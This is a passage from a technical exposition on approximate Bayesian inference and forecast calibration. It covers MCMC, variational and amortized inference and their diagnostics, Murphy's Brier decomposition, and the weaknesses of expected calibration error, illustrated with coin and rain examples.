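Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the slow method that the ecologists' networks replaced, moves from hypothesis to hypothesis so that in the long run it spends time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, each step proposes a random change to the current hypothesis and compares prior × likelihood for the new and current hypotheses. If the change raises this product, the chain moves to the new hypothesis. If the change lowers it, the chain moves with probability equal to the new value divided by the current one, and otherwise stays where it is for another step.

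After three heads in the coin example, prior × likelihood is 0.256 for the biased coin and 0.0625 for the fair one. A chain at "fair" therefore always accepts a move to "biased", while a chain at "biased" accepts a move to "fair" with probability 0.0625/0.256, or 0.244. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the chain visits "fair" 0.244 times as often as "biased". It spends 80.4% of its time at "biased", which matches the exact posterior. The chain never uses the total probability of the evidence, the sum over all hypotheses that makes exact inference require so much computation.

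To forecast the next toss, an agent can draw k hypotheses this way and average their predictions. Each draw predicts 0.8 with probability 0.804 and 0.5 with probability 0.196, so its variance is 0.3² × 0.804 × 0.196, or 0.0142. If the draws are independent, their average has variance 0.0142/k. Because the average is correct in expectation, sampling adds this variance to the expected Brier score. A single draw adds 0.0142, which is worse than ignoring the tosses (0.0083). Four draws add 0.0035, about the same as adopting the likelier hypothesis, and a hundred add 0.0001. Simulating the fourth toss k times and forecasting the fraction of heads would add much more, 0.192/k.

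Successive draws from a chain are usually correlated, so they carry less information than independent draws. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula for this loss. If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each further step, 1,900 draws carry as much information as 100 independent ones.

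A chain can also get stuck. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, built a 7 × 7 grid of hypotheses whose four quarters are separated by a barrier of very improbable ones. The chain moves one square at a time, and from most of the grid it accepts a step onto the barrier about once in 22,000 attempts. It can therefore appear to have converged after visiting only one quarter. A long enough run would visit all four quarters, but users have to stop at some point, so they look for warning signs such as disagreement between several chains. Grosse and colleagues point out that such diagnostics can detect particular failures but cannot confirm that a chain has converged.

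### Finding the nearest simple distribution

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with a search. The user picks a family of manageable distributions, often bell curves that treat each unknown quantity as independent of the others, and a program looks for the member closest to the posterior. It has to do this without knowing the posterior. For a candidate distribution q, define

$$w(H)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{q(H)}$$

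Everything on the right is computable. By Bayes' rule the numerator equals P(E)P(H | E), so ln w(H) is ln P(E) minus the logarithm of q(H)/P(H | E). Averaging over hypotheses drawn from q turns that last logarithm into a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln w(H)\big]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}=\ln P(E)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid E)\big)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the left side can't exceed ln P(E), the log probability of the data, which is why it is called the *evidence lower bound*. Since ln P(E) is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest bound has the smallest divergence.

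| Credence in the biased coin after three heads | Evidence lower bound | Divergence to the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.374 | 0.230 |
| 0.7 | −1.175 | 0.031 |
| 0.804 (exact) | −1.144 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.178 | 0.034 |
| 1 | −1.363 | 0.218 |

In a real problem the user sees only the middle column. The user can tell from the bound that 0.7 is better than 0.9, but not how accurate either one is. A value of −1.175 is excellent if ln P(E) is −1.144, as it is here, and poor if ln P(E) is −0.5. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017) point out in *AIDE* that the actual error of a variational approximation is usually unknown because the probability of the data is unknown. More computation doesn't remove the error, since the search can't find anything better than the best member of the chosen family.

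The last row of the table shows another weakness. Certainty that the coin is biased scores slightly better than an even split, although it rules out a hypothesis with a 20% chance of being true. Under the log score, applied to the coin's actual type, certainty would have an infinite expected penalty, because that score measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the posterior to q. Variational inference averages over hypotheses drawn from q, so the hypotheses that q leaves out never enter the average, and variational approximations tend to be overconfident. For example, an approximation that omits half of the posterior but otherwise matches it perfectly has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69.

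### Training a network on simulated cases

*Amortized inference*, the approach behind the ecologists' networks, does most of the computation in advance. A neural network trains on simulated pairs of hypothesis and data, usually with the log score as the penalty, which pushes its answers towards the exact posterior. For example, a network trained on simulated coins would learn that about 80% of the coins that gave three heads were biased. Once trained, the network handles each new case in a single pass.

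This saves time only when there are enough cases. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) compares a trained network with MCMC on a simple model of graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. MCMC took 33 minutes for 500 graphs, or about four seconds each. Training took 38 minutes, and the network then needed less than a second per graph. At those speeds, the network's total time, including training, drops below MCMC's at between 580 and 770 graphs. The two methods gave closely matching estimates with similar uncertainty.

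A user who changes the problem may have to retrain the network. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which deals with a psychological model of how people make quick decisions, calls it a key limitation that a network trained for one experimental design doesn't generalize to others. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) relaxes this restriction considerably. Its network receives a description of the statistical model along with the data, so one network with 4.55 million parameters can handle different priors, types of data and numbers of unknowns. The model's building blocks must be of types the network was trained on, though a small add-on can extend it to a new type.

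Ko and Domke's network always outputs a bell curve, which fits poorly if the posterior has two separate peaks. They can correct the output by *importance sampling*, which draws hypotheses from it and weights each by w(H). Suppose a network assigns the biased coin a credence of 0.7. The weights are then 0.256/0.7, or 0.366, for "biased" and 0.0625/0.3, or 0.208, for "fair". If 70% of the draws are "biased" and 30% are "fair", the weighted share of "biased" is 0.804, which is correct. With this correction, the network matches much longer runs of a leading form of MCMC with far less computation. The correction can't restore a hypothesis that the network never produces, but training with the log score makes such omissions less likely by penalizing them heavily.

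The larger worry is data unlike anything in the simulations. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, note that accuracy and stability get worse as the process that generated the real data departs from the one used in training. MCMC doesn't depend on training simulations because it starts afresh with each dataset.

One remedy, *self-consistency training*, uses the same ratio, w(H). For the exact posterior, w(H) equals P(E) for every hypothesis (0.256/0.804 and 0.0625/0.196 are both 0.3185). For the network that outputs 0.7, the two values are 0.366 and 0.208, and because they differ, we can tell that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one. The training adjusts a network to reduce the variance of ln w(H), and it works on real data, where the correct hypothesis is unknown. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized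 Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) found that it brought networks' answers closer to those of MCMC. But when datasets arrived one after another, training on the latest one could ruin performance on earlier ones, and preventing this required keeping a small store of old data or restricting changes to the network's most important parameters.

To test how far the benefit extends, Kucharský and colleagues simulated data centred on 0, ran self-consistency training on data centred on 5, and then had the network estimate the probability of new data under the model. Its estimates were nearly perfect at 5 and slightly off at 8. The benefits were inconsistent when the likelihood had no formula and a second network had to learn it. The check can also miss errors because the training procedure draws its hypotheses from the network's current answer. If the network is certain the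 coin is biased, it produces only one value of w(H), so the variance is zero.

Amortized methods can also target forecasts directly. Feng and Huan (2026), in *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions*, train networks to output the posterior predictive alongside the posterior, which avoids running a computationally intensive physical simulation for each sampled hypothesis. To keep the calculation manageable, their main penalty averages the logarithms of the hypotheses' predictions instead of the predictions themselves. On its own, this would shift the answer, from 0.741 to 0.753 in the coin example, so they add terms that pull the mean and variance back towards the correct values. In their tests, the forecasts were more accurate than those made by fitting the posterior first and then predicting from it.

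### An exact posterior sample for every simulated dataset

Most checks on these methods depend on a simple fact. Suppose the evaluator draws a coin from her bag, writes down its type and tosses it three times. We can write the probability that she ends up with type H and tosses E in two ways:

$$P(H)\,P(E\mid H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)$$

The left side describes what she did, and the right side describes an equivalent procedure in which the tosses come first and someone then draws the type from the exact posterior given those tosses. So the type in her notes is an exact posterior sample for the tosses she got, even though nobody has computed a posterior.

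The same holds for any model that a computer can simulate, even when it is hard to infer the hypothesis from the data. Simulation gives one exact posterior sample per simulated dataset, but none for real data, because the true hypothesis is unknown.

### Ranking the recorded hypothesis

*Simulation-based calibration*, introduced by Talts and colleagues, tests whether an algorithm's samples could have come from the same distribution as the recorded hypothesis. For each simulated dataset, the algorithm draws, say, 100 posterior samples of some quantity, and the tester counts how many fall below the recorded value. If the algorithm is exact, the recorded value and the samples are 101 draws from one distribution, so the recorded value is equally likely to have any rank among them. A histogram of the counts over many datasets is then flat.

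If the histogram isn't flat, its shape helps to identify the error. When the algorithm is overconfident, the recorded value often lies above or below most of its samples, so the counts pile up at both ends. When its samples are too spread out, the counts pile up in the middle. Samples that are systematically too low produce too many high counts. MCMC samples need thinning first, because correlated samples also produce peaks at the ends. Talts and colleagues ran the check on 10,000 simulated datasets from a straight-line regression. A widely used variational program put the slope far too low, while MCMC produced a flat histogram.

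An algorithm that ignores the data and draws from the prior also produces a flat histogram, because the recorded hypotheses come from the prior too. Many researchers thought the check could not avoid this limitation. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that it comes from ranking only the hypotheses' own values, and that ranking quantities that also depend on the data can reveal the problem. The paper particularly recommends the likelihood. Suppose an agent ignores the three tosses and picks a coin type at random. When its pick differs from the recorded type, the recorded type gives the tosses the higher likelihood about 70% of the time. With exact posterior samples, the figure would be 50%.

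The check also averages over every dataset that the prior can produce, while the user typically cares about one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the check to that dataset. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes it, the tester draws a hypothesis from the approximate posterior for the real data, simulates more data from that hypothesis, runs the algorithm on the real and simulated data together, and ranks the hypothesis among the new samples. This focuses the test on hypotheses relevant to the real data, but because they come from the approximation under test, the method seems poorly suited to finding regions that the approximation has missed.

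Either version requires hundreds of runs, which can be prohibitive for MCMC but take little time for a trained network. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for amortized inference, counts this speed as a decisive advantage. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) applied the test to a network on several standard problems, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. The posteriors were well calibrated on most problems but clearly overconfident on one, in which the network also had to learn to generate 92 columns of irrelevant noise.

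### Estimating the divergence itself

A histogram doesn't give the size of the error as a divergence. Justin Domke's *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference* (2021) does, by using the recorded hypotheses in a different way. The evidence lower bound averages ln w(H) over hypotheses drawn from the approximation. If we average it over exact posterior samples instead, the same algebra gives

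$$\mathbb{E}_{P(\cdot\mid E)}\big[\ln w(H)\big]=\ln P(E)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid E)\,\|\,q\big)$$

This average can't be below ln P(E). Subtracting the lower bound from it cancels the unknown ln P(E) and leaves the sum of the divergences in both directions, known as the *symmetric divergence*. For a credence of 0.7 in the biased coin, the averages are −1.116 and −1.175, a gap of about 0.06, and the true value of −1.144 lies between them. If an agent is certain the coin is biased, the gap becomes infinite as soon as a recorded coin turns out to be fair. The gap can therefore show that the agent has wrongly ruled out a fair coin, an error that the lower bound penalizes only slightly.

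In practice the tester has only one exact sample per dataset, so they have to average over many simulated datasets, and the result may not hold for a particular real one. The tester must also compute q(H). This is easy when q is a bell curve but usually impossible for MCMC, because the probability that a run ends at a given hypothesis is a sum over every path it could have taken there.

Grosse and colleagues avoid this problem for one type of sampler, which starts from the prior and introduces the evidence gradually by raising the likelihood to a power that increases in stages from 0 to 1. Each run also yields an estimate of ln P(E), which is too low on average. Starting from an exact posterior sample and running the stages in reverse yields an estimate that is too high on average. The expected gap between the two estimates is at least as large as the symmetric divergence between the sampler's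 output and the posterior. They call the method BREAD, for "bounding divergences with reverse annealing". It uses a technique called *bidirectional Monte Carlo*, which combines the forward and reverse estimates.

Because BREAD gives an upper limit, it can make a good sampler look worse than it is. On the grid with the barrier, the limit was 1.184, only 9% above the true symmetric divergence of 1.085. On an easy grid, the limit was 0.07, more than ten times the true value of 0.005, but still low enough to show that the sampler was working. The method also exposed a programming error in one system, where the "too high" estimates came out well below the "too low" ones. Grosse and colleagues traced this mathematical inconsistency to faulty code for drawing random numbers.

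BREAD's guarantee covers only simulated data. To see whether its results might apply to a real dataset, Grosse and colleagues fitted a model's general settings to that dataset, simulated data with those settings, and compared the sampler's behaviour on the real and simulated data. In all five models they tried, the forward runs behaved almost identically. This is reassuring for those models, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to real data.

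AIDE, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka's method, works on real data by replacing the exact posterior sample with samples from a slower algorithm that the user trusts. It estimates an upper limit on the symmetric divergence between that reference and the algorithm under test. Since it can't compute the probability of an algorithm's output directly, it estimates it by sampling internal random choices that could have led to the output. In one test, a sampler missed one of the posterior's two peaks. The sampler's estimate of ln P(E) suggested that it had nearly converged, but AIDE detected the missing peak. For ordinary MCMC, AIDE's limits are still too high to be useful, because researchers lack a good way to reconstruct how a chain reached its final state.

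A reviewer of the AIDE paper for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that a symmetric divergence shows how far apart two algorithms are but not which is better. The objection is right if the user trusts neither algorithm. But if one is a nearly exact reference, a small divergence from it is good evidence that the other is accurate, and a user with such a reference can still want a faster substitute for everyday work. In a test where the exact posterior was available, using the best approximate sampler as the reference instead barely changed AIDE's results. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka doubt that near-exact inference is feasible for most interesting models. They suggest first using BREAD to test a reference on simulated data, then using that reference to judge faster algorithms on the real data.

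## Calibration and how it differs from accuracy

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the probabilities it states match the frequencies that follow. Of the days on which it says 70%, for example, it rains on 70%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define perfect calibration by requiring, for every probability v that the forecaster states,

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{forecast}=v)=v$$

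Calibration applies to groups of forecasts, so a single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Two forecasters can both be calibrated even if one gives tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and the other gives it 30%, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of days.

Calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. Suppose someone loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one on a wet day. If they knew the exact chance of rain, they would do best to carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only a calibrated forecast can't do better than to treat it as the exact chance, even if the forecast leaves out a lot of available information.

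### Three forecasters and a hundred days

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 10% on 60 days, and it rains on 6 of them. B says 60% on the other 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. Forecaster C sorts the days into the same two groups as B but says 0% for the first group and 80% for the second.

A and B are perfectly calibrated, and C is overconfident. But B's and C's forecasts are useful for choosing a day for a picnic, while A's are not. A's forecasts lack *resolution*, which is how much the outcome frequencies in a forecaster's probability groups differ from the overall frequency.

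Calibration also differs from coherence. C is miscalibrated, but it is coherent if it gives dry weather 100% when it gives rain 0%, and 20% when it gives rain 80%. A forecaster that copies A's forecasts for rain and B's for dry weather is calibrated, because all its stated probabilities match the frequencies. But it is incoherent, because on 60 of the days it gives rain 30% and dry weather 90%, which add up to 120%.

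### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three terms, one of which measures miscalibration and another resolution. Put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k contains n_k of the N forecasts, all of which state v_k, and the event happens in a fraction f_k of its cases. By the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, the average penalty within the group is

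$$f_k(1-f_k)+(v_k-f_k)^2$$

The second part is the group's miscalibration. The first part is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over all the groups, it equals the variance of all the outcomes together minus the variance of the group frequencies around the overall frequency f̄. The average Brier score is therefore

$$\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(v_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

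| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B (10% or 60%) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C (0% or 80%) | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

C scores better than A because it gains more in resolution by sorting the days than it loses in calibration by exaggerating. Base-rate uncertainty is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

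Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term is also either an average score or a difference between two. The calculation uses the issued forecasts, the same forecasts with each replaced by its group's observed frequency, and a reference forecast that always equals the base rate. If the issued forecasts are C's, the replacements are B's and the reference forecasts are A's. C's miscalibration is then 0.172 − 0.15, its resolution is 0.21 − 0.15, and the base-rate uncertainty is A's score of 0.21.

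This form of the decomposition works for any scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change how the forecasters rank. Under the log score, A averages 0.611 and B averages 0.464, but C's average is infinite because C assigned rain zero probability on six days when it rained.

Siegert warns that the base rate can be too easy a reference. He used the continuous ranked probability score to evaluate forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees relative to a simple rule that predicts each summer from the one before.

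### Why a low calibration error can mislead

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. It is 0 for A and B, and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 for C. A therefore has a better ECE than C, although C has the better Brier score and its forecasts carry far more information about the weather.

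ECE can't be strictly proper, since A and B get the same score. On a finite record it isn't proper at all. Suppose the chance of rain is 10% on 60 of the days and 60% on the other 40, and the days are independent. A forecaster who knows and reports these probabilities has an expected ECE of about 0.043, because the observed frequencies will differ from 10% and 60% by chance. If the same forecaster says 30% every day instead, the expected ECE is only 0.031, because the chance deviations in the two groups partly cancel.

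The incentive to hide knowledge can be much stronger. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never states the same number twice, so each forecast forms its own group, where the observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The honest forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3, however many events there are. If a forecaster always says 0.5, their ECE shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error measured by ECE and other standard calibration measures, whatever the outcomes.

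In practice, people calculate ECE by grouping nearby forecasts into bins, so the result depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a forecaster says 49% before every dry day and 51% before every wet day, and half of the days are wet. With ten equal bins, the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 50%, and the ECE is 0.49. With eleven, both fall in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency are both 50%, and the ECE is 0. Gopalan and Hu use a version of this example to show that even without bins, ECE can jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. If the forecaster said 50% every day instead, the ECE would fall from 0.49 to 0. Siegert explains that binning can also stop the three terms of Murphy's decomposition from adding up to the Brier score, if forecasts within a bin differ.

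ECE also depends on the number of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, equally often, has an expected ECE of about 0.10 over 100 forecasts and about 0.01 over 10,000. An ECE of 0.10 is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration in a large test but none in a small one. Comparing two systems' ECEs is fair only if the tests are the same size and use the same bins.

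### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian agent can't foresee its own miscalibration. His theorem concerns an agent that forecasts rain one day at a time, sees each outcome, and always states its current conditional probability. A rule can select any set of days, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after a wet day", provided it uses only what the agent knows before each day's outcome. If the set grows without limit, the agent must be certain that the gap between its average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

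To see why, code rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, and subtract each forecast from its outcome. By the agent's own probabilities, each difference has an expected value of zero whatever has happened before. Surprises on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of each is at most 1/4. Their average over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which shrinks to zero. (Dawid uses a stronger argument to prove convergence with probability 1.)

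Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without feedback, an agent who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if it also regards them as independent. For example, an agent who must forecast a thousand tosses of the coin with two possible biases before seeing any of them says 65% for each, but is nearly certain that the frequency of heads will be close to 50% or 80%.

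Dawid's theorem conflicts with Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give probability zero to something that could really happen. Even if 80% of daily temperatures are above a coherent agent's medians for years, the agent must still be certain that the excess will disappear in the long run. Dawid wrote that this conflict had shaken his confidence that coherence applies everywhere.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that coherent forecasts are good, because every probability in it is the agent's own. Forecaster C can be coherent and certain that none of its "0%" days will be wet, but it is wrong about six of them. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no others. This person is coherent, but an ordinary week of weather would probably prove them wrong. Oakes (1985)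 showed that any coherent forecasting system would be miscalibrated under some possible pattern of weather, for example one in which it rains on only 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

An agent's actual record is therefore evidence about its model, but its expectation of being calibrated is not. Whether a check of the record reveals a false assumption can depend on which days it covers. Dawid considers an agent that assumes every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the others. If 30% of all days are wet, its forecasts will settle near 30%, and a check on all days will find nothing wrong. But if 60% of the days that follow a wet day are wet, a check on those days alone will show that the assumption is false.

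Kadane pointed out that no real person could meet the theorem's conditions, because they would have to anticipate every possible piece of future evidence and decide in advance how to respond to it. A bounded agent can therefore doubt its own calibration without becoming less coherent.

### Calibration without knowledge

Good calibration is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random.

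A forecaster needs randomness to guarantee calibration. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts are miscalibrated. The opponent can't do this if the forecast depends on a random draw that the opponent hasn't seen.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster tries to minimise the miscalibration term, the opponent tries to maximise it, and forecasts must be whole percentages. If the opponent has to announce its method first, including the probabilities of any random choices, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percentage. Over a long enough run, these forecasts will match the frequencies to within about a percentage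 point, so the forecaster has a good reply to every method the opponent could announce. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game loses nothing by committing first if it can randomise. Some randomised forecasting method must therefore work against every opponent, including one who knows the method.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to every test that ends after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would almost always pass. Someone who knows how the test works but knows nothing about the subject can also pass it with high probability. A proper score doesn't avoid this problem when there is only one forecaster, because the tester doesn't know the best expected score possible.

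These results assume a forecaster with unlimited computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a test that takes little computation to run, but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. Much of commercial cryptography relies on the presumed difficulty of that problem. An ignorant forecaster with bounded computation may therefore be unable to pass the test, even though the theorem implies that one with unlimited computation could.

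Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed comparing forecasters by checking whether each is calibrated on the days when a rival makes a particular forecast. A fails this check because it forecasts 30% on the days when B forecasts 60%, and rain falls on 60% of those days. B passes because A makes the same forecast every day, so the check is the same as ordinary calibration, which B satisfies. The Brier score also distinguishes A from B, and Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend it over calibration alone as a test of expertise.

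### Repairing miscalibration

*Recalibrating* a forecaster means replacing each probability it states with another, usually how often the event happened when it stated that probability before. If we change C's 0% to 10% and its 80% to 60%, we get B's forecasts, and the Brier score falls from 0.172 to 0.15. The correction requires a record of C's forecasts and their outcomes, but no knowledge of meteorology.

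Recalibration leaves resolution unchanged as long as different forecasts stay different, because the days remain in the same groups and only the probability assigned to each group changes. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction of weather models can always fix calibration in principle but can't improve resolution. No recalibration of A's forecasts would help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. By contrast, a forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day has an ECE of 0.25, and recalibration would make those forecasts perfect.

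These examples assume that the frequencies are known. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* explains that when someone estimates them from a limited record and scores the corrected forecasts on the same record, the improvement looks larger than it will be on new cases. In the extreme case where every forecast is different, each corrected forecast equals the outcome that followed, and the Brier score is a meaningless zero. Siegert suggests fitting a smooth curve to the record instead, for example by logistic regression.

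Foster and Hart showed how to recalibrate forecasts as the outcomes come in. Each time the original forecaster says 70%, the new forecast is the frequency of rain on the earlier days when it said 70%. If the original forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, then in the long run the new forecasts' average Brier score is lower than the original's by at least the original's miscalibration term. This holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even if the frequencies never converge. A more elaborate, randomised version also guarantees that the new forecasts are calibrated. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* extends these guarantees to outcomes that are quantities or one of several categories.

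A Bayesian cannot recalibrate and stay coherent. Its forecast of 70% already takes its past record into account, so changing it to 60% because of that record would give the same event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid thought the agent should still treat its own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system, which people modify or discard when it stops working. But he worried that nothing guaranteed this incoherent step would improve the forecasts. Foster and Hart's theorem gives such a guarantee for the Brier score, which seems a good reason for a bounded agent to recalibrate.

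### Better measures of calibration

Researchers agree on what perfect calibration is but not on how to measure departures from it, as *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) notes. Gopalan and Hu say a measure should be meaningful for decisions, feasible to estimate, stable when forecasts change slightly, and applicable beyond yes-or-no questions, but no existing measure has all four properties.

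One proposed standard is the *distance to calibration*, the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of 49% and 51% are only 0.01 away, since changing them all to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated. This distance fits the intuition that the forecasts are nearly calibrated, while their ECE of 0.49 contradicts it.

Forecasts and outcomes alone don't determine this distance. Suppose a forecaster says 40% on half of the days and 60% on the other half, and half of the days in each group are wet. Changing every forecast to 50% would make the forecaster calibrated, at a distance of 0.1. But suppose a sixth of the 40% days were certain to be wet and a sixth of the 60% days were certain to be dry. Changing only those forecasts to 50% would also make the forecaster calibrated, because the remaining days in the two groups are wet 40% and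 60% of the time. The distance would then be at most 0.017, with the same forecasts and outcomes.

The *smooth calibration error* can be computed from the record, and *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes it as essentially the best available approximation to the true distance. It is defined as

$$\max_w\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(\text{forecast})\times(\text{outcome}-\text{forecast})\big]\Big|$$

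where w assigns each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and its slope may not exceed 1. Without the limit on the slope, the maximum is the ECE, because w could be −1 at 49% and +1 at 51%. With the limit, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, and the error for that forecaster is about 0.005.

We can view each w as a test for telling the real world from a simulation with the same forecasts, in which a computer draws each outcome with the stated probability. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no test of its forecasts and outcomes can tell the two apart. ECE measures how well an observer with unlimited data and computation could tell them apart. Smooth calibration error measures how well a more limited observer could, using only tests that respond gradually to changes in the forecast. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) reports that recent work has largely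 settled which limited families of tests give a measure that is both meaningful and feasible to compute. Giving the observer more information about each case makes the standard stricter. For example, an observer who could also see the humidity might easily tell A's simulated weather from the real weather.

Another approach measures how much people lose by relying on miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose someone loses 0.05 by taking a needless precaution against rain and 0.95 by failing to take a needed one, so the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is at least 5%. Someone who trusts C's 0% forecasts goes unprotected on those 60 days and loses 5.7, because six of them are wet. If they corrected the 0% to 10%, they would take the precaution on all 60 days and lose 2.7. The *calibration decision loss* is the largest average loss that such corrections could avoid, over all decisions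 whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that it is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. Like ECE, it changes abruptly with small changes in the forecasts and requires a lot of data to estimate.

None of these measures removes the incentive to hide knowledge. Hartline and colleagues devised the first calibration measure that removes it completely. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, it puts the forecasts below the cut-off in one bin and the rest in another. In each bin, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all cut-offs.

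Hiding improves binned ECE because merging groups lets chance errors cancel. Merging has no such benefit here. If the outcomes are independent and the forecasts honest, the expected square of a bin's total is the sum of p(1 − p) over its days, so the sum over both bins is the same however the days are divided. In the rain example with 60 days at 10% and 40 at 60%, honest forecasts and a constant 30% both have an expected error of 0.0015. If the days are themselves a random sample, so the number of each kind varies, the expected error is still 0.0015 for honest forecasts but rises to 0.0021 for the constant 30%.

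The proof requires independent outcomes, but in sequential forecasting, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, outcomes often depend on one another. For that setting, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) takes an existing calibration measure, counts only the part above a small threshold, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. Over a long sequence, an honest forecaster almost always stays below the threshold, so the penalty is just the Brier term. Honest forecasts minimise that term in expectation, so the forecaster has almost nothing to gain by misreporting.

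## When the exact posterior is the wrong benchmark

The theorem that the exact posterior predictive has the best expected score assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the process behind the outcomes. It also ignores the computation each forecast requires. If the assumption is false, exact updating can produce worse forecasts than ignoring the evidence. If computation is limited, an agent can have all the information needed to settle a question and still get its best expected score by stating a probability well away from 0 and 1.

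### A coin outside the agent's hypotheses

A *misspecified model* is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the process that produces the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 65% of the time, but an agent considers only 50% and 90%, with credence 1/2 in each. Before any toss, it forecasts heads with probability 0.7, the average of the two. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 1.8, and each tail divides them by 5. After 13 heads in 20 tosses, the agent is 97% sure of the 50% hypothesis and forecasts 0.51, which is further from the true 0.65 than the 0.7 it would forecast if it had never updated.

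| Agent | Long-run forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates exactly | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.046 |
| Never updates | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.006 |

The excess is the divergence from the true chance of 0.65. Exact updating makes this excess nine times as large under the Brier score, even though the agent applies Bayes' rule without error and has unlimited evidence.

The posterior settles on 50% because of how the likelihoods grow. Over many tosses, the average log score of each hypothesis approaches the floor plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true chance p. The floor cancels when we compare two hypotheses, q₁ and q₂:

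$$\frac1n\ln\frac{P(\text{data}\mid q_1)}{P(\text{data}\mid q_2)}\;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1)$$

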